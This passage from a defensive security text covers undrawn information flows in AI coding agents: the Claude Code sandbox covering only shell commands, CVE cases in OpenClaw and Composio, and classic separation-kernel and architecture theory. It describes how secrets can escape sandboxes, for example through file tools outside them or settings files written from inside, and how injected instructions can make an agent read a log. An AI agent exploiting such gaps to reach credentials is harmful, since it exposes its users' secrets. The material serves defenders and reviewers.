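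Code analysis can also inherit mistakes from a diagram. Tuma and colleagues used design diagrams to configure the taint analyser FlowDroid with the sources to follow and the sinks each kind of confidential data was allowed to reach. This cut false alarms by 62 per cent in Eclipse Secure Storage, which stores passwords for a programming tool, and by 30 per cent in the hospital application iTrust. They believed that neither project had real leaks, so the experiment could not show whether the method hides real leaks. If the shop's designer wrongly listed the debug log as an allowed destination for the password, the analyser would stop reporting that flow.

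At least one reviewer should therefore start from the running system and list its flows before seeing the diagram.

### A sandbox that covers only the shell

Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses a shell command can reach. Suppose a designer configures it to block a file of cloud credentials, then draws a diagram of the file, the shell and the model context. The diagram correctly has no edge from the file to the shell. But the agent also has a tool for reading files, which runs outside the sandbox, so the diagram is missing an edge from the credentials file to that tool and another from the tool to the context.

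Anthropic documents that the sandbox covers only shell commands, so a rule that blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file does not stop the file-reading tool. Local MCP servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. *Secure agent setup*, from the documentation for Apache Magpie, a framework whose agents handle unpublished security reports, explains that a secure configuration needs both a sandbox to stop commands from opening the file and a separate permission rule to stop the agent's own tool. Neither layer protects a secret in the project's files, which the agent is allowed to read.

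The sandbox works as documented here, but it is wrong to draw it as a boundary around the whole agent. That mistake can expose a real key. In its lab test, Microsoft obtained ANTHROPIC_API_KEY through a file-reading tool that also ran outside the shell's sandbox. Other products have similar limits. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, sandboxes the agent's terminal and fetch tools but not language servers, extensions or external agents.

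Some edges exist only on certain machines, so a diagram that is accurate for one developer's laptop can be wrong for another's. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs shell commands without the sandbox, and on native Windows it always does. It may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after asking the user or a second model for approval. Claude Code has settings that stop it from starting without the sandbox and that turn off these retries.

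An edge can also appear when a file changes. Claude Code can show sandboxed commands a copy of a credentials file in which a placeholder replaces the secret, identified by a pattern the user supplies. On Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file by default. A change in the file's format could therefore let commands read the secret again.

A more thorough fix is to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which puts file tools, MCP servers and hooks behind the same boundary. But Anthropic notes that isolation does not change what goes to the model. If the credentials file is inside the container, the file-reading tool can still read it into the model's context.

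### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

Codex had the edge E→B until Bolin's 2025 change stopped its shell from inheriting the full environment. Three vulnerability records describe later omissions in other products: OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), Vulners' *CVE-2026-32002* and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59807* (2026).

| Product | Missing edge | What left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code before version 2.1.2 | From sandboxed commands to a settings file on the host | The sandbox protected the file only if it existed at startup |
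| OpenClaw, an AI agent, before version 2026.2.23 | From files outside the workspace to the image tool | The image tool did not enforce the workspace-only rule |
| Composio, a library that connects agents to outside services, before version 0.2.32-beta.283 | From local credential files to outside storage | One file-reading function lacked the path check |

In OpenClaw and Composio, the rule existed but one function did not apply it. A diagram with a single "file access" node behind a single check would have hidden the problem. A reviewer needs to give each function that opens files its own node, or confirm that all of them call the check.

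The Claude Code edge runs in the opposite direction, from the sandbox to the host. It can be dangerous even if it carries no secret, because a settings file can make the harness start programs outside the sandbox, and those programs can read what the sandbox hides from the agent. Techzine reports that Pillar Security found seven vulnerabilities in four coding assistants and reached a similar conclusion, that a sandbox protects only if all the software outside it treats the agent's files as untrusted. A diagram should therefore show what the agent can write as well as what it can read.

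### Policy architectures and separation kernels

Security researchers were studying channels missing from the system diagram long before AI agents. *From DSS to MILS?* (Rushby, 2011) divides computer security into the problem of enforcing a policy on where sensitive information may go and the problem that arises only because components share resources, such as a disk or a processor.

For the first problem, the designer draws a policy architecture, a diagram of boxes and arrows in which trusted components control the sensitive flows. In Rushby's example, a sensitive repository sends data to a trusted release agent, which removes the secrets and passes the rest to a network. No arrow goes directly from the repository to the network, and Rushby writes that "the absence of arrows" is often the key decision in such a design. The release agent has the same role as the shop's redactor.

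For the second problem, the mechanism that lets components share resources must not add arrows or boxes to the diagram. The edge L→B breaks this rule. Nobody designed a channel from the database tool to the shell, but both use the same file system, so the shell can read what the database tool writes.

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, had already proposed a way to enforce this rule. His example is a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they enter a network. A "red" component handles readable data and a "black" component handles the network. The channels between them may run through the encryption unit or through a censor that passes only routine message headers, but "there must be no others". If each component is in its own box, an inspector can see that only the permitted wires connect them.

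A separation kernel provides the same arrangement on one computer. It is a very small operating system that gives each component an environment it can't distinguish from its own machine, and provides only the specified channels between components. An early example, the Secure User Environment, occupied about 5,000 words of memory. Its designers excluded direct memory access entirely because some devices could use it to bypass the hardware that kept the components apart.

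Rushby suggests proving that no other channels exist by cutting the permitted ones. Software components communicate through shared objects, so if component A writes to an object X and component B reads from it, the analyst cuts that channel by giving each component its own copy of X. If a proof then shows that A and B are isolated, X was their only channel. This is easier than proving directly that there is no channel except X.

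The shop can turn this argument into a test. The only drawn edge into the model context is R→C, so the tester makes R return the same fixed text for every result, then does a paired run with two different passwords. If the password still causes the requests to the model to differ, it has reached C by an undrawn route. The replayed commands are identical, so any difference in the environment or files that the shell receives also points to an undrawn route into B. Unlike a proof, the test covers only the runs the tester makes.

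### Deriving security from a diagram

Chong and van der Meyden (2014), in *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security*, work out what has to be true of a system before anyone can draw conclusions from its diagram. They define the most that each component is allowed to know. Let w be a sequence of actions so far, and suppose that component v now takes action a. In simplified notation, the rules for another component u are:

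```
allowed(u, start)    = nothing
allowed(u, w then a) = allowed(u, w)                       if there is no edge v→u
allowed(u, w then a) = (allowed(u, w), allowed(v, w), a)   if there is an edge v→u
```

If there is an edge, u may learn of the action and everything v was allowed to know. Otherwise, u must learn nothing new. A system complies with the diagram if u observes the same things after any two sequences that give it the same allowed knowledge.

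Suppose the administrator sets DB_PASSWORD to heron-4417 in one sequence and to plover-9032 in another, and nothing else happens. The diagram has no edge from E to B, so it allows no information to reach the shell in either sequence. But if the shell inherits the variable, it receives a different password in each, so the shop's system doesn't comply with its diagram.

Chong and van der Meyden also let an edge have a filter function, which limits what may pass along it. The shop could put one on R→C to allow only redacted text. Chong and van der Meyden prove security properties for several example designs, including a multi-level database and an electronic election. Each proof holds for every system that complies with the diagram and in which each trusted component works correctly.

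### Comparing the design with the code

One way to find extra flows is to extract them from the code and compare them with the diagram. Gail Murphy and David Notkin developed this idea in the 1990s as reflexion models. An engineer maps parts of the code to boxes in the design, and a program compares the connections in the two. The result for each connection is one of three:

- **Convergence:** the design and the code both have it.
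- **Divergence:** the code has it but the design does not, as with an omitted edge.
- **Absence:** the design has it but the code does not, for example because a developer never connected the redactor.

Tuma and colleagues built a partly automated version for Java programs. It suggests matches between the diagram and the code by comparing names, data types and calls, so a box named "Get passwords" might match a method named getPassword. The user accepts or rejects the suggestions and adds any missing matches, and then the program runs again. In tests on five open-source projects, an average of 87 per cent of the matches suggested in the last round were correct, and they covered 92 per cent of the true matches.

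The program can then check whether the code handles data as the diagram specifies. To test this, Tuma and colleagues took four diagrams, added steps that the code did not contain, and counted how many of those steps the program reported as missing.

| Steps added to the diagrams | Added | Reported as missing | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting or decrypting data | 200 | 189 | 0 |
| Forwarding or combining data | 232 | 152 | 39 |

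These figures measure how well the program finds absences. They don't measure what share of the edges missing from a diagram it would find, because the researchers added steps to the diagrams rather than flows to the code. The program can list code flows that have no counterpart in the diagram, but a user has to judge them.

The results were also uneven. For one diagram of Eclipse Secure Storage, the program found only 1 of 15 missing forwarding or combining steps. One reason was that the project stores many kinds of data as plain text strings, so the data type did not distinguish them. The shop's tools would cause the same problem, since passwords, queries and error messages are all strings. Comparing code would also miss L→B, because the command that opens the log does not exist until the model writes it during the agent's run.

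### Tracing what the system does

Operating systems can record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. The shop's tester can turn on this recording, run the agent and match each event to an edge:

| Recorded event | Edge | In the diagram? |
|---|---|---|
| The database tool writes to debug.log | D→L | Yes |
| The harness starts a shell with DB_PASSWORD in its environment | E→B | No |
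| A shell command opens debug.log | L→B | No |

The tester should use fake credentials, since a record of each program's environment would otherwise contain real ones. An event counts as an edge even if it carried no secret during the test, because a log that was harmless when the shell opened it may contain a password after the next database error.

Tracing can't find a flow inside one process. If query_orders runs in the harness's own process, an exception can pass from D to C without opening a file or contacting another program. Different methods therefore find different edges:

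| Omitted edge | Comparing code | Tracing activity | Searching the model request for a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| E→B | Only if the analyser accounts for inheritance | Yes | No, if R removes the marker |
| L→B | No | Yes, if a command opens the log | No, if R removes the marker |
| D→C | Yes, if it follows exceptions | No, inside one process | Yes, if the tester makes the database fail |

### Drawing every edge that nothing blocks

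Drawing every edge unless someone can name what blocks it is safer than drawing only the edges people think of. A forgotten flow then causes a false alarm instead of false assurance that secrets can't reach the model.

Chong and van der Meyden provide a rule for finding these edges. It starts with lists of what each component can write and read. If one component can write to something that another can read, the diagram must allow a flow from the first to the second. The database tool can write to debug.log and the shell can read it, so that flow belongs in the diagram even if no command has ever opened the file. The rule relies on the lists being accurate and on each component staying within them.

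The reviewer can check the undrawn edges in rounds instead of investigating all 23 at once. In the shop, the search reaches E, D and L, so the reviewer starts with the six edges from those nodes to B and C. If nothing blocks E→B, the reviewer draws it, and the search then reaches B. Only edges into C remain to be checked, and they now include B→C, so this method catches the pair of edges that broke Property 1 only in combination. Each round either reaches a new node or ends with a reason for every remaining omission, so there can't be more rounds than nodes.

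A colleague should be able to test each reason, so it should give a mechanism, such as "The shell runs as a user who cannot open the log." "Our commands never read the log" is not enough, because an injected instruction can make the model write a command that reads it.

The resulting diagram will contain some paths that carry no secret, and a reviewer may spend an afternoon ruling one out. This is usually better than assuming without evidence that a path doesn't exist, but a team with hundreds of components will have to start with those that hold credentials.

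### Enforcing the missing edges

For some omitted edges, a reviewer's judgement is not enough, especially when a component runs commands from a model. Chong and van der Meyden describe several ways to enforce the omission. Military systems often put components on separate processors or networks and connect them with devices that let data through in only one direction. A separation kernel uses the processor's memory protection for the same purpose, though components that share hardware may still have covert channels between them. Alternatively, static analysis can verify that each component's code touches only the data it is allowed to use.

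The shop could get part of this protection by running query_orders in its own process under its own operating-system user and giving the shell only a short list of environment variables. This would be weaker than a separation kernel, because an ordinary operating system is far larger and offers many more ways to share data. But an engineer could inspect these particular settings instead of relying on a general belief that the shell cannot get the password.

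### Repairing the diagram and the claim

When someone finds an omitted edge, the first response is often to fix the code and leave the diagram alone. That leaves the original claim in place for every version that had the flow. Suppose a trace at the shop reveals L→B. A fuller repair has five steps:

1. **Add the edge.** The designer draws L→B, even if the log held no password when the shell opened it.
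2. **Rerun the check.** The search now finds the path E→D→L→B, so Property 2 fails.
3. **Withdraw the claim.** The designer tells everyone who relied on Property 2 which versions are affected. If a shell command may already have read the password, the shop replaces it.
4. **Fix the system.** An administrator moves the log to a folder that only the database tool's user can open, and runs the shell as a different user. The designer can then remove L→B, note what blocks it and run the check again.
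5. **Add a test.** The tester puts a marker in the log and has the shell try to read it. The test should fail on the old version and pass on the new one, and it should run again after every change to the agent.
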